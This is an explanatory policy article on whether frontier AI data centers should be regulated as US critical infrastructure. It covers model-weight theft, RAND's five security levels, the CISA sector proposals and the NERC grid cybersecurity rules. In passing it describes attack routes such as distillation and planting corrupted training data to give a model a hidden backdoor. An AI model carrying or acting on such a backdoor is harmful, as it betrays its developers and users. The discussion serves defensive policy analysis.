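# Should frontier AI data centers be regulated as critical infrastructure?

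## What would be protected, from whom, and what "critical infrastructure" means

Frontier AI data centers are the very large computing sites where a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would cripple the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety. The power grid is the standard example. Policymakers and researchers disagree about whether frontier AI data centers should count as critical infrastructure, and about what that would mean in practice. Some want binding security rules for these sites, like the rules for nuclear reactors and high-voltage substations. Others want the government to add AI to its list of critical sectors and offer help without imposing new duties, and a third group opposes both approaches.

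### Training clusters and model weights

A company trains a large model on a training cluster, which is a large set of linked AI chips together with the buildings, power supply and networks that keep them working. Training repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers inside the model, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy of the files and enough chips can run the model.

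Someone who stole a model's weights would pay to run the model but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they condense all the computing, data and algorithmic improvement that went into training. For models of that period, it gives training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a thousand tokens (fragments of words) through a finished model cost less than half a cent.

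Unlike plutonium and most other things that governments guard, model weights can be stolen without going missing. A thief copies them and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice; according to RAND, most intrusions by state-grade hacking groups go undiscovered for years. The copy runs on suitable chips in any country. Police can in principle find stolen plutonium and return it, but there is no way to recall copied weights, because investigators who recover one hard drive can't tell how many other copies exist. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, and points to press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Whoever holds stolen weights also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risk to that of models whose developers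 deliberately publish the weights, except that stolen models may have none of the safeguards.

Weights are easier to defend than know-how because they form a discrete digital object that a company can keep in a few places and monitor, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). The weights of frontier models also take up terabytes, so a narrow enough connection to the outside world makes theft over the network very slow. One of RAND's stricter recommendations would cap the total data leaving the protected system each year at a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 percent, at which rate a full copy would take 20 years.

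But the weights also leave the training cluster. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service customers reach online, and copies running on another organization's premises. A security rule for one building covers only the copies in that building. An attacker will look for the others, and the experts who advised RAND gave state attackers the top feasibility score, 5 out of 5, for finding and using a less secure copy.

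### Three different harms

Arguments for regulating these sites tend to run together three things that can go wrong. They have different victims and call for different defenses.

The first risk is theft of model weights. The developer loses its investment and its lead, but everyone else bears the risk of what the thief does with the model, such as cyberattacks or weapons work. The developer has no commercial reason to count that risk in full when it sets its security budget. This is the main economic argument for having rules.

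Sabotage or an outage at the site would harm the data center's owner, the developer (often a different company), and whoever depends on the service. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives examples of such dependence, including drug reviews at the Food and Drug Administration, fraud detection at banks and military targeting. But these services depend on data centers that run models. An outage at a cluster that only trains them delays the next model, and the public might not notice for months. A rival state might still think the delay worthwhile. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from an industry task force (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), argues that states have strong incentives either to acquire models that can automate AI research or to keep rivals from having them. The draft also covers less visible sabotage,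 such as planting corrupted data that gives a model a hidden backdoor.

The third harm is one the site can cause to its surroundings. Grid operators must constantly balance electricity supply and demand. A cluster that suddenly stops drawing power, or whose demand swings as thousands of chips start and stop together, can disturb voltage and frequency for everyone nearby, even without an attack. The utility and its other customers bear the consequences, which may not affect the cluster's owner at all.

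Protecting against one of these harms can make another worse. At the top of RAND's security scale, staff must leave a system down rather than break a security policy to fix it, for example by plugging in an outside device. That rule makes sense for protecting a secret, but it would be strange for a public utility, because people depend on the service staying up.

### The five security levels

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers into categories by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and define a security level for each category. The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

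| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 26 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 40 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | 40 |
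| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | 41 |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with decades of built-up access | 17 |

The levels draw on the report's list of 38 attack routes in nine categories. Some are ordinary, like tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting outdated software. Seven involve physical access, including armed break-ins and military takeovers. Five are specific to AI, including distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers. Physical security at a data center doesn't prevent distillation. The last column of the table counts the measures in RAND's overview of each level. The total is 164, excluding the line at each level that carries forward the earlier measures.

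To connect routes to levels, the researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The experts helped score how likely each type of attacker would be to succeed with each route against an average technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each defense then goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route it blocks. Of the 38 routes, Nevo and colleagues put the number open only to states at eight in one chapter and "about a dozen" in the summary, but their table of scores shows at least nine. Four of those nine are physical, including the armed break-in. Guards and walls like those at nuclear sites therefore matter most for a company trying to stop a government, while passwords and software updates matter more against criminals.

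SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Two years later, it is still a goal. The task force behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft's first version concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and custom hardware.

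The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes uneven security commitments among AI developers. Some commit to protecting model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. The report adds that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

A regulator would have some difficulty copying the scale into law. RAND's scale covers theft but not sabotage, so a site could meet SL5 and still be easy to shut down. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop anyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND also presents its lists of measures as a guide for security teams and says explicitly that they are not a standard or a compliance regime.

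### What the law calls critical infrastructure

US law defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the ..." that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on the nation's security, economic security, public health or safety, or some combination of these (42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)). The definition comes from the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, which Congress passed shortly after the September 11 attacks.

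According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, financial services, water, chemicals and nuclear reactors. AI is not one of them, although data centers have ties to the existing information technology sector. Each sector has a lead agency, called its Sector Risk Management Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates across sectors.

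The definition depends on what happens when something stops working, so it fits outages well. Theft is the harm that worries security researchers most, but the definition fits it least, because a cluster whose weights someone has copied is neither incapacitated nor destroyed, however grave the consequences for national security. When the concern is harm to the grid, the vital asset is the grid, and the data center is a hazard to it. The poor fit with theft probably doesn't defeat the case for designation, since the government could designate AI because of what outages would do and then ask for protection against theft as well. The 2001 wording is also not the only test in federal use. In 2002 Congress directed the US Sentencing Commission to amend its sentencing guidelines for computer crimes, and the amended guidelines treat infrastructure as critical if it is "vital" to national defense,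 security, the economy or public health, with no mention of incapacity.

The US government has also applied the label loosely. In 2006 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that a national database of critical assets had grown from 160 entries to 77,069 in three years and included petting zoos and water parks.

### Designation is one thing, regulation another

A sector designation is a government decision to list an industry as critical. It brings a lead agency, channels for sharing threat information and free security advice from CISA. It does not by itself require any company to adopt security measures. The partnerships it creates are voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they often depend on private owners' willingness to take part and pay for improvements. A designation also now offers less than it did, because the Trump administration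 ended the legal framework for confidential talks between companies and government in 2025 and had not replaced it by early 2026.

Binding rules come from a source other than designation, usually a specific statute, license or contract. The Secretary of Energy can order grid operators to take emergency measures because a separate law, with its own definition of critical *electric* infrastructure, grants that power. Nuclear reactors had federal security rules decades before anyone drew up a list of critical sectors. By contrast, shopping malls and stadiums belong to a designated sector, commercial facilities, that relies almost entirely on voluntary cooperation. A government could likewise bind AI developers without designating them, and *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches one such regime. The campaigners for an AI sector seem to accept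 that designation and binding rules are separate, since ARI asks the President for a designation and Congress for a separate power to set security baselines.

Membership of a critical sector can, however, carry a legal duty. A 2022 law directs CISA to make certain companies in these sectors report serious cyber incidents, which is a much weaker requirement than preventing them. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and was still gathering comments on it in February 2026.

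Neither the critical infrastructure label nor the rules that come with it guarantee much protection against the most capable attackers on RAND's scale. Nevo and colleagues cite a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure, and they conclude that existing requirements and resources do not consistently keep foreign states out.

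Since the word "critical" settles so little, a security regime has to be judged by its working parts, and four questions bring them out.

1. **What does it require?** A prescriptive standard names the measures, such as a fence of a certain height. An outcome-based standard names the result, such as defeating a given attacker, and leaves the means to the operator.
2. **Who checks?** At one extreme is self-attestation, a company's own signed statement that it complies. At the other, government inspectors visit and stage mock attacks.
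3. **What happens on failure?** The answer may be a fine, a lost license or contract, a shutdown order, or nothing.
4. **What does it cost, and who pays?** Money is only part of this. Of the measures that RAND lists for SL4 and SL5, its experts argued most about the ones likely to slow down research and make it harder for colleagues to work together.

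## The American proposals to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector

The campaign to add AI to the federal list of critical sectors grew in 2026, after data centers became targets in a war. On March 1, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps attacked three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that the strikes disrupted internet services. *Securing the Stack* gives no details of physical damage.

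The strikes hit commercial cloud sites in the Persian Gulf, so they are weak evidence about the risk to training clusters in Texas or Tennessee. A sector designation also wouldn't provide air defenses. The American Security Project itself expects physical attacks inside the United States to come more often from Americans than from foreign states, and reports that protesters have already used homemade explosives against equipment such as data center generators. But the strikes did show that a government would treat a data center as a military target, and advocates of designation have cited them since.

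### From a House hearing to December 2026

In late April the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee discussed the idea at a hearing. Its chairman, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, complained that the current framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk to data centers and leading the response to an attack, the trade site ClearanceJobs reported. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, urged Congress to designate both data centers and space systems. He warned that without better security, adversaries would "steal, corrupt, and disrupt" the data the economy depends on. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, all the witnesses said yes when a member asked whether Congress should follow Britain in treating data centers as a separate sector.

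Two reports then made proposals that differ in what they would designate. In June the American Security Project proposed making AI data centers the seventeenth sector, limited to the largest and most strategic facilities, with CISA as lead agency. The President could do this by amending National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), the 2024 document that lists the current 16 sectors. The think tank also offers a House bill, H.R. 5927, as an alternative, but by the think tank's own description the bill would not create a new sector. It would extend the Defense Production Act, which lets the government steer private production for national defense, to certain AI projects.

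ARI's report, which followed on August 20, proposes a much wider sector. The sector would include models and their weights, data centers, chip design and manufacturing, the platforms that deliver AI to customers, and power plants and fiber lines built for AI sites. The difference matters for theft because weights move between buildings, and only ARI's definition would cover them wherever they are.

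Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, partly agrees with these proposals. At a conference in June, he said that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," and named data centers and communications networks. He described AI itself as derived from infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He also said that CISA was shifting its focus from broad sectors to the specific systems whose disruption would do the most harm. By that measure, a large cloud site serving hospitals and banks would probably qualify as critical well before a cluster that only trains models.

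No designation had been publicly reported by early December 2026, and a White House decision in August suggested less support for one. Its revised national security science and technology strategy no longer treats data storage and data centers as critical technology, according to TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage*. The strategy's list of critical technologies is separate from the infrastructure sectors, so the change doesn't directly affect them. Two former Homeland Security officials still expect some form of designation in time. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that it would eventually reach companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as well as data center operators. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary, expects it to cover at least frontier models.

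### What designation would bring

A company in a newly designated AI sector could expect five things.

- It would have a lead agency to coordinate with industry and with the rest of the government. Both reports want CISA.
- It would receive threat intelligence. ARI wants the President to order intelligence agencies to assess the risks to AI and share their findings with companies where the law allows.
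- It could use federal services, many of them free, including help with incident response and continuity of operations, security software, and a federal system called Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation.
- The government would include AI in the National Risk Management Plan, a summary for the President that appears every two years. It would also pick out "systemically important entities" within the sector, which get priority for federal help.
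- It would have to report serious cyber incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), once the rule under that law takes effect.

Several of these benefits are now worth less than they were. In late August, CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six types of free security assessment, which it called redundant (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). Sharing threat information also depends on a separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they pass warnings to the government. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it only for limited periods. Infrastructure operators were still asking for a ten-year renewal in November 2026 (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing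 law*).

CIRCIA is the only item on the list that would impose a duty. Under the planned rule, companies would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed Congress's deadline and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, with the question of who must report still open, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review there on November 10.

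Even a finished rule would do little about stolen weights, because a company can report only the intrusions it notices, and the most capable thieves often go unnoticed for years. It is also unclear whether bringing AI companies under the rule requires a new sector. Many data center operators already take part in the information technology sector, and CISA could cover them through it if the rule's final scope is broad enough. The American Security Project makes the narrower argument that without a designation, the government can't apply reporting standards to data centers as a separate industry.

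### What would still need a statute

Nothing on that list requires a company to protect anything, although the American Security Project writes that NSM-22 gives lead agencies authority to set minimum security requirements. A presidential memorandum can tell an agency to use the powers Congress has already granted it, but it can't create new powers over private companies. CISA is also unlikely to become a regulator. McKay recalls that Jen Easterly, its director under President Biden, often stressed that the agency did not intend to become one.

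Even with a designation, Congress would have to act before anyone could enforce security standards at a training cluster, inspect the site, fine its owner or require background checks for its staff. The American Security Project attributes the absence of federal background checks to the lack of a designated sector, but shopping malls have been in one for years and that brought no such checks. ARI distinguishes more clearly between designation and legislation. It wants Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force that would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers and work with companies on enforceable standards. It also wants Congress to fund research on data center security through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

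### CISA's four-part test

There is a test for new sectors, though the President isn't bound by it. The 2021 defense authorization law told CISA to recommend a way of choosing them. As ARI summarizes the result, a candidate should meet four conditions:

1. It is a recognizable collection of assets, systems or networks with a common function.
2. Disrupting it would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety.
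3. Existing rules and institutions don't manage its risks adequately.
4. It would gain something meaningful from the coordination that designation brings.

ARI concludes that AI passes. The result depends a good deal on what one means by "AI."

Data centers easily meet the first condition because they are identifiable buildings that do much the same thing. ARI's wider sector is less clearly defined because it combines chip factories, software developers and fiber lines, which have different owners and weaknesses. Several of these already belong to other sectors.

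The evidence for the second condition is strong for some sites and weak for others. Three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold 63 percent of the American data center market, so a failure at one could spread widely. The American Security Project counts more than 440 federal uses of AI whose outputs are the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. ARI also cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI applications at least several times a week, but frequent use doesn't show that they couldn't cope without them. Some of ARI's other examples have little to do with frontier models. It notes, for instance, that banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade, longer than today's large language models have existed. Clusters used only for training are the hardest facilities in the proposed sector to fit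 under this condition because they have no customers who would lose service, even though they hold some of the most valuable weights.

AI looks strongest on the third condition. Outside government contracts, no federal rule sets a security baseline for the sites where companies train frontier models. ARI is right that this is a gap, but designation wouldn't fill it because it wouldn't create a binding rule.

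The coordination argument for designation is stronger than critics allow. A developer can hire good security staff, but it can't see what a foreign intelligence service is planning, and it may not know that a competitor has just suffered the same intrusion. ARI argues that a company can protect only its own systems, and that the government can coordinate security across firms. It is less certain that the government would do this well. The lead agencies for existing sectors had to submit their first assessments of AI risks in those sectors by January 2024. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the assessments and found that Homeland Security's guidance had not directed agencies to fully measure either the likelihood of an attack or the harm it could cause.

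### Space systems and the bioeconomy

Space and the bioeconomy, which covers industries built on biological technology, were also recently considered as new sectors, but neither was added. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, recommended designating space systems in a report that Montgomery co-wrote. The report argued that adversaries had already attacked space systems, other critical sectors depended on them, they had unusual technical features, and much of their ground equipment was abroad. CISA proposed evaluating both space and the bioeconomy. When President Biden issued NSM-22 in April 2024, he kept the list at 16 sectors.

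According to ARI, senior officials explained the refusals at the time by saying that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector." ARI argues that neither reason applies to AI, because space already had regulators in the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission, while AI faces threats found nowhere else, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights.

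The comparison with space helps ARI less than it supposes. Officials said they did not designate space as a sector because all sectors use it, and ARI's main argument for designating AI is that all sectors use AI. Andersen's view that AI derives from other infrastructure reflects similar reasoning. ARI has a good reply, which is that satellite operators need a federal license and AI developers have no equivalent requirement. But that gap is at least as good a reason to pass a licensing law as to create a sector.

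ARI's case is stronger on the bioeconomy. Few industries keep as much of their value as AI does in files that a thief can copy while leaving the originals in place, and few have so many customers building on a handful of products. The methods of attack are more familiar. Most of the routes on RAND's list are not specific to AI, and existing sectors already deal with phishing, bribed insiders and outdated software. AI differs mainly in how much a single successful theft could matter.

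Neither refusal binds a later president, but they show that dependence and documented attacks were not enough to secure designation in 2024. Space advocates are still trying, and at the April hearing Montgomery again asked for a space sector led by NASA.

### Whether CISA could carry another sector

The strongest objection is that CISA, the agency that would do the work, may lack the capacity for it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it." He said policymakers "trade substance for ceremony" if CISA loses capacity while data centers grow more important.

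CISA has lost a lot of capacity. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million and eliminate nearly a third of its positions. Congress settled on a cut of around $300 million, but about a third of the staff left anyway through layoffs and attrition. The President's proposal for 2027 would give CISA about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025. James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape earlier US cyber policy, told McKay that if there is a point at which the agency stops being functional, "We've reached it." CISA has also lost AI expertise. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and that it didn't get initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, when other agencies did.

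Andersen responds that the agency is rebuilding. In September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had promised to refill about 600 jobs (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). But the new staff may not be the kind an AI sector would need, because CISA was looking for general infrastructure experts rather than advisers who know one sector (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*).

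The advocates acknowledge the problem. The American Security Project pairs its proposed sector with more money and staff for CISA, and ARI asks Congress to build up federal capacity. But the President can create the sector alone, while Congress has to approve the money. The designation could easily come first, leaving AI companies to compete with everyone else for CISA's remaining resources. Lewis describes local water utilities with a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. Frontier developers can much more easily afford their own security assessments. They can't buy classified intelligence about foreign attackers, so a designation that focused on supplying it would be easier to defend than one that gave them access to every service.

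### Overlap and the fight over who leads

Some doubt that a separate sector is needed. Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology industry's threat-sharing center, told the April hearing that data center companies already belong to it and take part in discussions of critical infrastructure. In July the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI, a program for convening companies and officials that replaces arrangements the department scrapped in 2025. According to Hayden, the program lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If he is right, CISA could add OpenAI or Anthropic without a new memorandum and offer them most of what a new sector would.

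Advocates reply that the present arrangement splits responsibility. Data centers fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications, and Ogles complained that nobody clearly leads when a data center is attacked. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a telecommunications trade group, saw a benefit in giving data center companies their own coordinating council. That is a reasonable argument for a council, but creating one probably doesn't require a seventeenth sector.

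A brief from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, goes further and rejects the whole framework as "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task." It argues that nearly anything can count as critical infrastructure under current policy, so the category doesn't help a regulator decide what to cover. This objection is stronger against ARI's broad sector than against the American Security Project's short list of large sites. It still applies to both to some extent, because any binding law would need its own definition of who is covered.

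Hayden predicts that agencies would fight over which of them should lead an AI sector. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy under President Trump, and he recalls that the attempt to create a space sector stalled partly because every agency had to agree on which one would lead it. Jessica Maksimov, one of ARI's authors, told CyberScoop that CISA is the natural choice because it already leads eight sectors and can coordinate across departments.

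Others see those eight sectors as a reason for caution. After Chinese hackers broke into American telecommunications companies, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee questioned how CISA had handled its role as that sector's lead agency. Andersen seems to put limited weight on the formal designation. In March he said that the agency with the best relationship to a company should take the lead regardless, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*. That may be sensible during an emergency, but it makes it less likely that a new sector would have one clearly responsible agency, which was the main thing Ogles wanted. Kolasky thinks CISA is well placed to lead on AI, but he warned against simply telling a new sector to work like the other 16, because those are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning."

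## The electric grid's mandatory cybersecurity standards

Power companies' security rules come from a 2005 statute, not from the sector's place on the list of critical sectors. Under the statute, a federal agency approves standards for the high-voltage grid and can fine companies that break them. These standards have applied to companies since the late 2000s, and anyone who wants binding rules for AI sites can learn more from them than from the debate over designation.

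### From voluntary rules to federal law

In 1965, a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. The government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them. For decades a company could ignore NERC's rules without penalty, and Mitch and colleagues report that some did not fully follow them. In August 2003, overgrown trees and failed alarm software in Ohio set off a blackout that reached about 50 million people. NERC had asked for legal power to punish violators, and Congress granted it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

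Under that law, NERC drafts the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, approves them. Either can enforce them. According to *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, NERC filed its first set of mandatory cybersecurity rules in August 2006, building on a voluntary standard from 2003. FERC approved these Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in 2008.

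Utilities had a reason to want binding rules for one another that AI developers mostly lack. One utility's carelessness can black out its neighbors' customers, so each utility benefits when the others comply. An AI developer is harmed much less directly when a rival's model weights are stolen. To the public, the two industries look more alike, because a foreign government that wants a frontier model only has to steal one from the least careful company that has one.

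### How a standard gets written

Teams drawn mostly from the companies that will have to comply write the first draft of the rules. The team now working on cloud computing has ten members, according to *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* (Folkerth, 2026). Nine come from utilities, grid operators or a grid operators' association. Lew Folkerth himself works for ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that audit companies alongside NERC.

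The team publishes drafts for comment, and then the industry votes. Under the procedure NERC has long used, a standard passes with two-thirds of the vote, weighted so that no single part of the industry can pass it alone. NERC's board adopts the standard and files it with FERC, which holds its own comment period and either approves the standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a problem, but it can't legally write the standard itself.

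New standards take years to adopt. In October 2022, a NERC review recommended new protections against a coordinated attack on many small grid facilities at once. NERC filed the resulting standard in December 2024. FERC proposed to approve it in September 2025 and did so on March 19, 2026, according to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Approval came almost three and a half years after the recommendation, and companies then get more time to comply.

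On the same day, FERC approved 11 revised standards that accommodate virtualization, the practice of running several software-based computers on one physical machine. Commercial data centers had relied on the technique for many years. FERC opened an inquiry into it in February 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3, and NERC filed the new standards in July 2024. Under FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), compliance becomes mandatory around mid-2028, although companies can opt in earlier. Two of the 11 standards already had successors, which FERC also approved that day.

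A process this slow can work for rules about things that change little, such as who may enter a building, but it would work poorly for rules about attacks specific to AI, some of which might appear and become obsolete between a rule's first draft and its compliance date.

### One control center under the rules

A company might run dozens of wind, solar and gas plants from a single room. Together the plants could produce 2,000 megawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors.

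Under CIP-002, the company must first list the computer systems whose failure or misuse would affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes, then rate them as high, medium or low impact. High ratings go mainly to control centers that run large transmission networks or balance supply and demand across a region. A center that controls generation rates medium if it controls at least 1,500 megawatts, so this one is medium. Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address?* counts more than 100 requirements and sub-requirements for medium- and high-impact systems, while a low-impact center faces only a short list of basic protections.

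The company must also put the control center's network behind an electronic perimeter (CIP-005). An engineer who logs in from home must go through an intermediate machine, over an encrypted connection, with more than one proof of identity. The room needs a physical perimeter (CIP-006), with a badge reader or similar control at the door, a log of everyone who enters and an escort for visitors. A high-impact center would need two different controls at the door.

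Before anyone gets unescorted access, the company has to confirm the person's identity, check seven years of criminal history and provide security training (CIP-004). It must repeat the background check at least every seven years. When it fires someone, it has 24 hours to cut off their access. Because the check looks for past crimes, it would probably miss an employee with a clean record whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited, which is one of the threats that most worries AI security researchers.

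CIP-007 sets deadlines for software updates. At least every 35 days, the company must check for new security patches and decide which ones apply to its systems. It then has another 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a plan for limiting the risk without it. A known flaw can therefore remain unpatched for 70 days without a violation, and for longer if the company has a plan. CIP-010 requires companies to record how each system is configured and to check regularly for weaknesses, and CIP-009 requires them to keep and test recovery plans.

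Once a company determines that hackers have caused a reportable incident, it has one hour to notify CISA and the industry's threat-sharing center (CIP-008). The rule planned for critical infrastructure in general would allow 72 hours. The company also needs a plan for judging the risks posed by its suppliers of new equipment and software (CIP-013). This duty falls on the buyer because NERC has no authority over the firms that make the equipment.

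The newest standard, CIP-015, requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, because standards built around perimeters do little to stop an attacker who has already crossed one. FERC approved its second version in August 2026, according to *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, a post by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities. A separate standard, CIP-014, covers physical attacks on substations.

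Most of this is ordinary good practice, but unusually, a company can be fined for skipping it. Much of it would carry over to a training cluster, except for the first step. CIP-002 identifies systems by how quickly their misuse would disturb the grid, but a thief can copy model weights without disturbing anything. Under a rule for AI, companies would have to start by finding every copy of the weights. The standards also don't apply to a data center that only buys electricity. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent FERC a proposal for such customers in November 2026, but the proposal deals with their effect on the grid.

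### What auditors look at

NERC and its regional bodies audit companies periodically and set new priorities each year. The 2027 plan has five risk areas instead of seven, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*. Auditors judge compliance from a company's own documents, as FERC explains, and don't normally try to break into its systems. The company therefore has to keep evidence that it did each task.

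FERC's staff also leads a few audits itself, sometimes on site, and publishes the lessons without naming the companies. In both fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the staff found that most protections met the standards but some possible violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) and Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*.

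Some 2026 findings concern companies that were in the wrong category or in none. Some owners of new solar, wind or battery plants had started selling power without registering with NERC, and one had operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering. In other cases, several power plant operators had each rated themselves low impact, although one affiliate or vendor controlled all their plants from a single point. Counted together, the plants crossed the medium-impact threshold, and an attacker who took over that control point would have controlled all of them.

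An AI rule with a size threshold would have the same problem. A developer could train one model across several sites that each fall below the threshold, or keep a full copy of the weights in a small building that isn't on any inspector's list. The threshold would have to be based on what a single intrusion could reach.

### Fines and secrecy

The 2005 law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum above $1.5 million. Actual fines are far lower. Companies report most violations themselves, partly because they can then expect more lenient treatment. NERC closes most cases as minor, with no fine.

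Two larger cases show how far actual penalties fall below the maximum. In 2018 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large California utility, agreed to pay about $2.7 million after a contractor copied records of more than 30,000 PG&E computer assets to its own network, where anyone on the internet could read them for 70 days. At the maximum of $1 million a day, a single violation of that length could in theory have cost $70 million. Model weights might leak in a similar way, since PG&E's own perimeter could not protect data that a contractor had taken outside it.

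The following year Duke Energy accepted a $10 million fine for 127 violations, the largest CIP penalty at the time. NERC blamed weak management as well as individual lapses. Duke's revenue in 2018 was around $24 billion, so the fine equaled less than four hours of revenue. A fine of that size probably matters less to a big utility than the orders to repair its security program and the attention of its regulators. It would matter even less to companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers.

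NERC's public notices named neither PG&E nor Duke. PG&E's name came out through a public records request, and journalists identified Duke. In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed publishing each violator's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the fine. Utilities objected that such a list would help attackers choose targets. In September 2020 the two staffs decided instead to keep the filings on CIP violations entirely confidential. Outsiders have since had to rely on totals and anonymized lessons.

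The utilities' objection to publication is good while a weakness remains open, but much weaker once the company has fixed it. Delaying publication until then would have addressed most of the objection. Under full secrecy, customers and investors can't tell a utility with a minor lapse from one that repeatedly commits serious violations, so the prospect of embarrassment no longer adds to the deterrent effect of a small fine.

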